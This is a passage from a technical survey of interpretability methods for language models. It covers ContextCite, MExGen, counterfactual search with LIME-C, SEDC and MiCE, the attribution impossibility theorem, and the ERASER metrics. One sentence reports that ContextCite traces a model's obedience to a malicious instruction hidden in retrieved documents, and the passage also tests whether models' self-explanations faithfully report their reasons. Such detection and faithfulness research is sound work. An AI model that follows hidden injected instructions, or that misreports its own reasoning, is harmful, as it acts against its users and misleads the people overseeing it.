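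The paper's results on generated text are mixed. One test removed words with a probability that depended on their attributions, then measured how much the model's predictions shifted at every fifth generated token. A larger shift is better. On biographies written by Mistral 7B, saliency scored 0.481 and integrated gradients 0.578, both worse than random values at 0.615. On the same task with Llama 3.1 8B, saliency scored 0.732 and random values 0.663. Accumulated noise may contribute to the poor results on Mistral, but the test can't establish the cause because it didn't vary the length of the answer.

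The amount of computation also depends on the method. A user can add the log-probabilities of the answer tokens and differentiate the total in a single backward pass. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses second derivatives, instead combines separate attributions for each answer token, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of answer tokens.

### Which parts of the prompt to score

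A feature can be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole passage. A long document has thousands of tokens, so testing whole sentences takes less computation. Removing a sentence also leaves more natural text than removing a token or word, but a high value for a sentence doesn't show which of its words matter. Long units also tend to have larger effects because they contain more. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore divide each value by the unit's length before deciding which units to remove first in their tests.

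The prompt also contains a question and usually some instructions. Deleting "Would the reviewer watch this film again?" would change the output more than deleting any sentence of the review, but only because the task would be missing from the prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues keep the question, system prompt and template text in place and don't assign them attribution scores. This is sensible when the user wants to know which part of a document led to the answer. It would be a mistake in a study of whether models' explanations mention hints that affected their answers, since the hint may be in the instructions. In such a study, the hint and any worked examples in the prompt need to be separate features. Whichever features are used, a self-explanation should draw on the same set of units as the attribution method, or differences in segmentation will look like differences in faithfulness.

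### ContextCite

ContextCite applies LIME's basic idea to a language model that answers from documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the parts of the documents sources and mainly use sentences. The method has four steps:

1. Draw n random subsets of the sources, with every subset equally likely, so that about half the sources are missing each time.
2. For each subset, give the model the remaining sources and compute the probability p that it would write the original statement.
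3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model with the lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero. The coefficients are the attribution.

In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a document with 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but the lasso can find a good solution if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was usually the case in summarisation and question answering.

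Because ContextCite removes many sentences together, it can credit both sentences when two make the same point, as the equally weighted LIME fit did for "superb" and "delightful". On three datasets, with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 subsets matched or beat leave-one-out (another name for occlusion), attention weights, gradient norms and semantic similarity. When the model followed a malicious instruction hidden in the documents, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

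Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, the sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it. When someone asks a model which sentences mattered, the model may well list the ones that support its answer. Comparing that list with ContextCite's results would then partly measure the difference between supporting a statement and causing it.

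### MExGen and its substitutes for probabilities

ContextCite needs the probability the model assigns to a given text, which most commercial APIs don't provide. Even an API that lists the most likely alternatives for each token may not be enough, because after a deletion, tokens of the original answer may be too unlikely to appear in the list. MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, can work from text alone. The model writes a new answer to each perturbed input, and MExGen scores how similar the new answer is to the original.

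They tried five such substitutes. Sim compares numerical representations of the texts as wholes, while BERTScore compares them token by token. BARTScore and the closely related SUMM use the probability that a second language model would produce the original answer from the new one. The fifth estimates whether one answer logically implies the other. This is appealing for yes-or-no questions because "the reviewer liked it" and "the reviewer didn't like it" are similar in wording but opposite in meaning.

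None of the substitutes closely reproduces the log-probability ranking. When the small model DistilBART summarised news articles from the XSUM dataset, the rank correlation with log-probability attributions was 0.58 for BERTScore and Sim and 0.43 for BARTScore. In a user study with 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought BERTScore attributions explained the model better, against 35% for log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that having access only to the text may sometimes lose nothing. But the participants could judge only how plausible the explanations looked, and log-probabilities remain the better choice when they are available.

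To limit the number of calls, MExGen searches from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the document into sentences and compute an attribution for each.
2. Rescale the values so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1.
3. Select sentences that are among the k highest and above a threshold.
4. Split those into phrases or words, leave the others whole, and compute attributions for the mixture.

For a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 801 calls. Scoring whole sentences first takes 41 calls. Splitting the top three sentences into words then leaves 37 sentences and 60 words to score, which takes 97 more calls, for a total of 138.

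The attributions can come from leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP. The last two are variants of LIME and Shapley values that need less computation. C-LIME removes at most two or three units together and uses about five to ten perturbed inputs per unit, whereas LIME uses thousands in total, regardless of the input's length. L-SHAP evaluates only combinations of a unit with its near neighbours.

MExGen's search can miss words that matter. With larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use only leave-one-out for the sentences, so two sentences that make the same point can both get values near zero, and MExGen may never split them. The rescaling also gives the sentence that counts most against the answer a value of −1, so MExGen doesn't split it either, even though someone seeking a different answer may want to strengthen its words.

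### MExGen's tests

Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units until 20% of the tokens were gone and measured how much the output changed as they did so. The table gives the area under that curve, where higher is better. PartitionSHAP is a version of SHAP that groups tokens into spans, and it had at least as many model calls as MExGen. XSUM and CNN/DM contain news articles to summarise, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The models and scores differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

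| Data and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| XSUM, Llama 3 8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DM, Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |
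| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |

MExGen beats PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. Leave-one-out is nearly as good as the other two versions, so it can serve as a simple baseline in this kind of test with little loss in performance.

For the comparison with self-explanation, the model was shown its own summary and the article, with the same units numbered, and asked to list the units that had been most important for producing the summary.

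| Data and model | Score | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, Granite 3.3 8B | log-probability | 18.9 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM, Granite 3.3 8B | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM, DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/DM, Granite 3.3 8B | log-probability | 17.3 | 17.4 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/DM, Granite 3.3 8B | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
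| CNN/DM, DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

With log-probabilities, MExGen's scores are about double those of self-explanation, or higher. The gap is smaller with BARTScore, and self-explanation ties with leave-one-out for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/DM.

The test favours MExGen in several ways. Each MExGen attribution measures the effect of deletions on the same score that the test uses, while the models explained themselves without access to that score. Dividing values by length helps a method when the test limits the number of tokens removed, but the self-explanations are plain rankings with no values to divide. The question may also have led the models to list sentences that support the output instead of sentences that caused it. The table also has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much better than chance the self-explanations were. The result supports using MExGen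 to find text whose deletion changes the output. It is weaker evidence about how well a model can report its reasons, and newer models might do better.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Suppose a model reads a review and writes "The reviewer calls the acting superb, so the review is positive", followed by the answer "positive". To measure the influence of "superb", a researcher can delete it from the review, then either keep the original reasoning or have the model write it again.

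If the model's original reasoning stays in the input after "superb" is removed from the review, the input still contains the model's earlier conclusion and a quotation of the removed word. The probability of "positive" might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98. This drop measures the direct effect of "superb" on the answer, apart from its effect through the reasoning. If the model writes new reasoning each time, the share of "positive" answers might fall from 0.80 to 0.60. This drop is the total effect, and estimating it requires many samples.

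A third possibility is to keep the original reasoning but include its probability in the score:

log P(reasoning and answer | x) = log P(reasoning | x) + log P(answer | x, reasoning)

"Superb" now gets credit for making that reasoning likely, and each perturbed input needs only one run of the model. But the score again mixes the decision with the wording, since the model would be unlikely to quote "superb" from a review that doesn't contain it, whatever it concluded. *DeltaTrace* (2026) similarly explains the reasoning and answer together, using the model's internals to give each token one signed contribution. With Qwen3.5-9B, it beat an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure of faithfulness and on 12 by another.

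Other methods examine the reasoning steps between the prompt and the answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) divide the prompt, reasoning and answer into units, delete one unit at a time, and measure the log-probability of every later unit with its text held fixed. A linear fit then estimates each unit's influence on each later one. This takes about 40 runs for a prompt of 10 sentences and a response of 30 units. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they report improvements of up to 15–30% over an earlier masking method, depending on the model, and 70–165% over prompting. They limit their claim to one particular piece of reasoning and note that regenerating it takes much more computation. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires such resampling.

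The intermediate text can also receive attribution that should go to the prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) finds this in models that reason about images, where the reasoning tokens receive strong attributions and the visual evidence behind them receives weak ones. It corrects for this by adding up the contributions along all direct and indirect paths. If a word contributes 0.1 to the answer directly, and also supplies half of a reasoning step that contributes 0.8, its total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. *Tokengeist* (2026) uses a similar method for conversations, repeating the attribution on each earlier reply until it reaches text that the model didn't write. Both methods need the attribution to be right at every step, so errors can multiply.

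*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, which shows when the model settles on its final answer. This check is useful before choosing a method, because holding the reasoning after that point fixed will hide most of the prompt's influence.

An attribution method should measure the total effect when it is compared with self-generated counterfactuals, because testing such a counterfactual also means submitting the edited input and letting the model reason again from the start. But this takes a lot of computation. In the earlier example, detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 for each of 40 words took 1,640 calls. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, the model would write about 1.6 million tokens to explain one answer.

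## Turning an attribution into a counterfactual

A researcher can check a self-generated counterfactual by submitting it to the model, but an attribution only ranks the parts of the original input. To compare the two, the researcher must first convert the attribution into a changed input. One way is to delete the highest-ranked words until the model's answer changes. Another is to mask those words and have a second language model, the editor, replace them.

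### Deleting words in ranked order

The first conversion has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for the answer the model gave.
2. Rank the features from the most positive value to the most negative.
3. Delete the top feature and run the model on what remains.
4. While the answer stays the same, delete the next feature too and run the model again, up to some limit.

In the four-word review, "superb", "delightful", "slow" and "film" have Shapley values of 1, 1, −1 and 0, and gradients of 0, 0, −1 and 0. The table follows three rankings until F falls to 0 or below, which changes the answer to "negative". Where words tie, it shows the worst-case order.

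| Ranking | Order of deletion | F after each deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | "superb", "delightful" | 0.5, −1.5 |
| Gradient, with its sign | "film", "superb", "delightful" | 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 |
| Gradient, absolute value | "slow", "film", "superb", "delightful" | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 |

The Shapley ranking reaches the true counterfactual, "slow film", in two steps. The gradient gives "film" the same score as the two words of praise, so their order is random, and the procedure deletes "film" unnecessarily two times in three. Ranking by absolute value is worse because it deletes "slow" first, which makes the review more positive, raising F from 0.5 to 1.5, and it can end with an empty review. Gradient norms always have this problem because they have no sign.

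One repair, pruning, is to put each deleted word back in turn and leave it there if the answer stays changed. Starting from the empty review, this restores "slow" and "film" and keeps the two words of praise deleted. It takes only four more runs of the model, and all three rankings then give the same counterfactual. Pruning is therefore sensible for building the best possible baseline, but not for comparing attributions, because it hides the differences between them.

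Ranked deletion changes the decision with the fewest possible deletions when the score is a sum of one term per feature, because deleting the k features with the largest terms lowers the score more than any other k deletions could. Interactions between features break this guarantee. In the three-feature system from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, with Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10, the procedure first deletes the feature worth 10, which can't change the decision. It then has to delete the other two, although deleting only those two would have been enough.

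### LIME-C, SHAP-C and SEDC

In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) tested ranked deletion with LIME and Kernel SHAP, and called the resulting methods LIME-C and SHAP-C. Each method scored 5,000 perturbed inputs to compute the attribution and could then delete up to 30 features. LIME normally keeps only the K most important words, but LIME-C keeps them all so that it doesn't run out of words to delete.

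They compared both with SEDC, a search that Martens and Provost designed to explain document classifications. SEDC deletes each feature alone, without computing an attribution first, and stops if one deletion changes the predicted class. Otherwise it takes the deletion that moved the score furthest towards the other class, tries deleting each remaining feature along with it, and continues from the most promising set found so far.

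The first round of SEDC is the same as occlusion, but SEDC measures the effects again after each deletion, which helps with redundant words. In the four-word review, deleting any one of "superb", "delightful" or "film" leaves F at 0.5, so SEDC chooses one of them arbitrarily. If it chooses "superb", the next round finds the counterfactual, because deleting "delightful" now lowers F by 2. If it chooses "film", the next round achieves nothing.

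All three methods are shortcuts, because a complete search soon becomes too slow. Ramon and colleagues, for example, wanted to know why a model had classified someone as male from the 34 films he had watched. The smallest counterfactual removed six films. A complete search may have to try up to 1.7 million combinations of six or fewer films to find it, and theirs took almost two hours.

The comparison covered 13 data sets, three of text and ten of behaviour, such as films watched or pages liked on Facebook. With linear models, the methods hardly differed. SEDC found a counterfactual within its limits for 99.0% of predictions on average, LIME-C for 98.5% and SHAP-C for 97.2%. With nonlinear models, the averages were 88.5% for SEDC, 91.8% for LIME-C and 89.3% for SHAP-C. The next table gives the median number of features deleted for some of the nonlinear models, counting only predictions for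 which every method succeeded. The random method deletes features in random order and keeps a deletion only if it lowers the score.

| Data | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about airlines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Newsgroup posts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Films watched (the larger of two sets) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Facebook pages | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Libimseti, a dating site | 2 | 4.2 | 5 | 19 |

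The random column shows how much the results depend on the dataset. An airline tweet has about eight usable words, so even random deletion soon removes the right one. A good result on the tweets is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is useful. The newsgroup posts have over 60 usable words, and there ranking words by attribution improves much more on random deletion.

SEDC failed because of the kind of redundancy in the four-word review. For some nonlinear models, no single deletion changed the score, so SEDC began with an arbitrary choice and could use up its 50 rounds without finding a counterfactual. On the Facebook data it succeeded for only 70.3% of predictions, compared with 92.7% for LIME-C, which can detect redundant features because it deletes many at once. SHAP-C had a different problem on a fraud data set, where it gave every feature a value of zero whenever the input had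 more than 12 features. Raising the number of perturbed inputs from 5,000 to 7,000 solved this.

Ramon and colleagues recommend LIME-C as the best all-round choice because its success rate and running time were both stable. SEDC's median time was below one second on every data set, but its slowest search took 212 seconds. LIME-C and SHAP-C never took more than about nine seconds. For images, *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) reports average times on 100 photographs of cats of 2.79 seconds for SEDC, 26.13 for LIME and 34.76 for SHAP.

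The recommendation may not carry over to LLMs, where each run of the model is slow or costs money. If a 40-word review has a three-word counterfactual and SEDC never has to backtrack, it tries 40 + 39 + 38 = 117 perturbed inputs. LIME-C needs about 5,000 at the same settings. Ranked deletion with occlusion needs fewer than 50, but it is the method most easily misled by redundant words. SEDC also needs a score to guide its search, because if the model returns only an answer, a deletion gives no information until the answer changes.

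Fernández-Loría and colleagues extend SEDC so it can avoid features a person can't change. They give each feature a cost and first search the sets of features that lower the score most per unit of cost, so a feature with infinite cost is never selected. With a language model, the same method could keep the question and instructions in a prompt unchanged.

### Filling the gaps with an editor

Deletion can only remove evidence. The classifier gives "slow film" a score of −1.5. Deleting "slow" raises the score to −0.5, deleting "film" doesn't change it, and deleting both words also gives −0.5. No deletion makes the review positive, although a person would simply replace "slow" with "superb". A self-generated counterfactual can add words too, so comparing it with deletion is unfair whenever the model's answer depends on something missing from the text. Ramon and colleagues avoided most such cases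 by explaining only predictions of the rarer class, which usually depend on evidence that is present.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduces a method that uses an attribution to choose where to edit a text and a language model to generate the replacement words. In the first of its two stages, MiCE trains the editor, a small T5 model, on texts from the same task. It computes the gradient of the label's logit, takes the L1 norm for each token, and masks the 20–55% of tokens with the highest norms. The editor receives the label and the masked text and learns to restore the missing words, which teaches it which words go with which label.

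The second stage produces the counterfactual:

1. Mask some of the highest-ranked tokens in the text and put the desired new label in front of it.
2. Have the editor write 15 versions of the missing parts, and run the classifier on each.
3. Repeat this at four masking levels between 0% and 55%, using a binary search to find the lowest level that works.
4. If no version gets the desired label, keep the three most promising and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

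Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers built from RoBERTa-large, using each classifier's second most likely label as the target for the edit. The table compares MiCE with a variant that masks tokens at random. Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, as a percentage of the words in the original.

| Task | MiCE: answer changed | MiCE: edit size | Random masking: answer changed | Random masking: edit size |
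|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% | 100% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 26.1% | 96.8% | 37.8% |
| Exam reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% | 79.9% | 44.0% |

The success rates are little help in judging the attribution. Random masking also changed the answer for every film review, and an editor that skipped the first stage of training did so in 99.5% of cases, because each later round of the search can try up to 180 versions. The edit sizes are more informative, since edits were about a third to a half larger with random masking. But Ross and colleagues describe the random masking as a change to the first stage, so part of the gain may come from a better-trained editor rather than from better choices of where to edit.

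Using a gradient norm is less of a handicap with replacement than with deletion, because it measures how sensitive the score is at a position, which is relevant whether the present word helps or hurts. Masking "slow" in the four-word review can still produce a counterfactual if the editor replaces it with "dreadful". However, gradient norms were barely better than chance on Llama models in the verb test of Arras and colleagues. A different attribution would probably be better for rebuilding MiCE with a current LLM, such as AttnLRP, or occlusion if the model is only available through an API.

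Many inputs have several small counterfactuals, and MiCE finds just one of them. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with edits that people had written to reverse the sentiment of 76 film reviews. People changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%, but MiCE changed only 29.8% of the original words that people had changed. Some of MiCE's edits revealed shortcuts in the classifier. In one enthusiastic review, MiCE turned the classifier's answer negative mainly by replacing "7/10" with "4/10", so the classifier apparently relied more on the number than on the text around it. Across 902 small edits, MiCE changed ratings unusually often.

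MiCE took about 15 seconds per film review and doesn't guarantee that every part of an edit is necessary. LIME-LLM, a newer method, also produces texts meant to get a different answer, and a user could keep the ones that do as counterfactuals. CERTA and Minun generate counterfactuals specifically for models that match database records.

### Why a high value may not change the answer

The converted counterfactual can be larger than necessary because an attribution and a counterfactual describe different things. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also show that a feature with a Shapley value of 0 can matter as much to a decision as any other. Take a system that answers "yes" when

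A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3

is at least 1, with all three features equal to 1. The total is exactly 1, and removing any one feature lowers it to 0, so each is a counterfactual explanation by itself. The Shapley values for the decision are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The third feature gets 0 because it helps in two of the six possible orders, hurts in two and makes no difference in the rest. Ranked deletion would find a counterfactual in one step by removing the first feature, but it would stop there and never reveal that the third mattered as much.

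They found similar problems in real data from Lending Club, a platform for loans between individuals. They simulated a lender that refuses credit when a logistic regression predicts a probability of default above 23%, and computed Shapley values for the decision. The loan amount ranked first for all four refused loans they examined. They then searched for counterfactuals by replacing features with their averages. Loan 1 had six explanations and Loan 4 had fifteen, but the only explanation common to both was that the loan amount was too high.

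In another test on Loan 4, only the loan amount and the applicant's income could change. Each had a Shapley value of 0.5, and changing either one was enough to get the loan. When the lender was stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both, but the Shapley values were still 0.5 each.

This criticism is fair for Shapley values computed on the yes-or-no decision, but weaker for those computed on the score. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of default are a sum of one term per feature. If the baseline is the average of each feature, a feature's Shapley value for the log-odds is exactly how much the log-odds would fall if that feature were replaced with its average. A user who also knew how far the applicant was from the threshold could find every counterfactual by adding these values. Computing Shapley values on the decision discards that distance.

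Adding up attributions to predict the effect of a deletion stops working when features interact. "Superb" has a Shapley value of 1 and the review's score is only 0.5 above the threshold, so the sum implies that deleting "superb" will change the model's answer, but the deletion doesn't change it.

The choice of replacement value also affects the explanation. Loan 1 was $16,122 above the average loan but only $123 above what a regression predicted for similar applicants. With the predicted values as replacements, the loan amount no longer appeared in the explanations. The only remaining explanation was that the applicant's income was $32,568 lower than predicted.

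### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* turns this difference into a test. The researchers argue that LIME and SHAP mainly measure whether a feature is sufficient for the answer, while counterfactuals show whether it is necessary. They measure both by restricting a counterfactual search:

necessity of a feature = share of requested counterfactuals found when only that feature may change

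sufficiency of a feature = share found when everything may change − share found when everything except that feature may change

For "superb" in the four-word review, a search that can only delete words gives a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 − 0 = 1.

The researchers applied this to the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest in three data sets about income, loan repayment and credit risk, with 200 test cases from each. They generated counterfactuals with the method of Wachter and colleagues and with DiCE, which looks for several counterfactuals at once and favors sets that differ from each other. On the credit-risk data, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced a counterfactual. The sufficiency of the top features was close to zero on both the income and the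 credit-risk data.

The loan data was an exception because one feature, the lender-assigned grade, dominated the model. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases, and changing it alone was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. Even so, its sufficiency was below 20% when DiCE searched for counterfactuals.

These results are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they first appear. They compare changing one feature with changing any combination of the other 17, which would usually produce more counterfactuals even if the ranking were perfect. Necessity also falls when the search has to find eight different counterfactuals, because a feature with only two values offers one alternative, so its necessity can't exceed 1/8. Higher-ranked features did generally have higher necessity, as conversion by ranked deletion requires.

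That pattern did not hold on a hospital data set with 222 features, where a model predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted. Changing only the feature that LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many valid counterfactuals as changing only the feature it ranked first or second. For about a quarter of patients, the third-ranked feature was the nurse's rating of the case's severity. The average LIME and SHAP values were also almost uncorrelated.

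The researchers also turned counterfactuals into attributions by scoring each feature on how often it changed across the generated counterfactuals. On the credit-risk data, DiCE's scores had correlations below 0.25, and sometimes negative, with those from LIME and SHAP. In 98% of cases, DiCE's two most important features were ranked 13th and 18th by LIME. Some of this disagreement arises because DiCE rewards variety, which spreads its changes over many features. Scores from the simpler search agreed moderately with LIME and SHAP, and less with DiCE.

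A single feature is often the wrong unit for these questions. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines necessity and sufficiency for sets of features, which captures interactions between them. For example, "superb" and "delightful" are necessary for the positive answer only as a pair. Ranked deletion also produces a set, so it can find such a pair even when the attribution scores each word separately. But both words must rank near the top, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common post-hoc methods don't reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

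### The impossibility theorem

The examples so far are individual failures, which a better attribution method might avoid. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result for a large class of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The attribution is complete, so its values add up to the change in the score from the reference input.
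- The attribution is linear. If the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would have if its function were the whole model.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly raising a feature would raise or lower the score, and answers by applying a rule, possibly a randomized one, to the attribution. The rule has a worst-case chance of being right over all models where the score rises, and another over all models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule based only on the attribution, these two chances add up to at most 1, the same total as flipping a coin, which is right with probability 0.5 in each case. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as whether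 or not the model responds to the feature at all.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. Suppose each model has one feature, x, which is 1 at the input and 0 at the reference input. The user wants to know how the score changes as x varies between 0.8 and 1.2. The table gives each model's scores, which vary linearly between the listed points.

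| x | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

By completeness, the attribution for x is the score at 1 minus the score at 0, which is 1 for both models. But raising x raises Model A's score and lowers Model B's. A rule that uses only the attribution must treat both models the same way, so any improvement on one comes with an equal loss on the other. The construction works for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, because the model's score can change as much as necessary between that region and the reference. With more features, linearity allows the same construction, since the models can depend on x alone.

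The plain gradient is 1 for Model A and −1 for Model B, so it gives the right answer to this question. It isn't complete, and the theorem doesn't cover it. It has this advantage only for very small changes, as the four-word review showed.

### From worst cases to real models and words

A worst-case result may not hold for trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

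The image results are hard to interpret because each feature was one pixel, which seldom has much influence alone. The questions also suit local methods, whereas SHAP compares the input with typical examples from the data, which may be far away. It isn't surprising that the resulting values are of little use for predicting the effect of a 10% change. Still, the experiments show that people who use SHAP values for such questions, as some published studies have, can't rely on trained networks being simple enough for this to work.

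The theorem doesn't apply when the features are words that are either present or deleted. The proof is for continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to features with more than a few possible values, but such a word has only two. If the reference is the empty text, there are no values in between at which the model's output could vary, and in a model with a single word the Shapley value is exactly the effect of deleting it. With several words, interactions between them can still make the attributions misleading.

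Replacing a word differs from deleting it because thousands of words could take its place. A value of 1 for "superb", computed by deletion, doesn't constrain the model's output when "superb" is replaced with "decent" or "overpraised". Self-generated counterfactuals usually replace words, as Llama's edit did in the example from Randl and colleagues. A researcher therefore can't use an attribution computed by deletion to determine which replacements will work.

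*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Its central proof relies on different models fitting the data about equally well, so the result is a serious problem for drawing conclusions about the data, but less of a problem for explaining one trained model.

### Checking each edit

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what anyone can infer from an attribution alone, but converting the attribution into a counterfactual also involves running the model on edited inputs. When LIME-C deletes two words and the answer changes, the user sees the effect of that edit and doesn't have to infer it.

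Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user who evaluates the model at enough random points near the input can detect whether it responds to a feature, with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the score can't change arbitrarily fast. However, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example with ten features, detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% reliability takes about 20,000 evaluations.

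An attribution can shorten the search for a counterfactual by suggesting which edits to try first. If the suggestions are bad, the search may take longer, delete more than necessary or reach its limit without an answer, but it never returns a counterfactual that failed the check. On the newsgroup posts, LIME-C typically needed one deletion, compared with eight for random order, so the ranking clearly helped there.

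If the model's answers vary on the same input, one changed answer may be due to chance, so the user has to submit the edited input several times. A changed answer also doesn't show that the missing word mattered, since the model may be reacting to the broken grammar instead.

Checking edits also gives the converted attribution an advantage over a self-explanation. LIME-C may test up to 30 sets of words and MiCE hundreds of rewritten texts, and each reports only an edit that works. A model prompted to write a counterfactual usually gets one attempt and no feedback. A researcher can make the comparison fairer by letting the model try again after a failed edit, with the same number of checks, or by fixing the size of the edit in advance and testing only the first edit each method proposes.

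## Measuring attributions and self-explanations on one scale

Comparing a list of important words with an edited input requires a shared measure. The explanations must also be the same size, because naming more words or changing more text makes most tests easier to pass.

### Scoring a list of words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out the two most common measures, along with seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let x be the input, r the listed words, and p the probability of the model's original answer:

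comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing important words should lower the model's confidence. Sufficiency should be low, because the important words alone should preserve that confidence.

In the four-word classifier, the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^−F), which is 0.622 for the full review. The table shows the scores for four possible lists, with differences calculated from unrounded probabilities.

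| Listed words | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "delightful" | 0.182 | 0.440 | 0.818 | −0.195 |
| "superb", "film" | 0.622 | 0 | 0.818 | −0.195 |
| "superb" | 0.622 | 0 | 0.818 | −0.195 |
| "film" | 0.622 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.245 |

Comprehensiveness distinguishes the first pair, which is a good explanation, from the second, which is a poor one. Sufficiency can't, because one word of praise is enough to keep the probability high. For single words, however, comprehensiveness is 0 for both "superb" and "film", and only sufficiency shows that "superb" supports the answer. Researchers should therefore report both measures.

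The negative values arise because "slow" is missing from the shortened reviews. A list that included "slow" would score worse on sufficiency, even though "slow" affects the model. Sufficiency therefore penalises explanations for mentioning evidence against the answer.

To score a whole ranking, one can delete the words in order and average the drops in probability. For L words, Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use

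(1/(L + 1)) Σ [p(x) − p(x without the l highest-ranked words)], for l from 0 to L

Some papers instead report the area under the deletion curve, which is p(x) minus the average drop, so lower is better. For the four-word review, the Shapley ranking has an average drop of 0.225 and an area of 0.397. Ranking by the absolute gradient, which deletes "slow" first, can give an average drop of −0.068 and an area of 0.691. To save computation, DeYoung and colleagues delete only the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a text of 16 tokens, the average length in one of their datasets, the top 1% and 5% each amount to less than one token.

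All these measures can miss large effects when the model is nearly certain. A fall in predicted probability from 0.999 to 0.99 adds only 0.009 to comprehensiveness but lowers the log-odds by 2.3, more than deleting both words of praise does in the example. Comparing log-odds as well avoids this problem.

Rank agreement compares two rankings with each other and doesn't run the model at all. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation,

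ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

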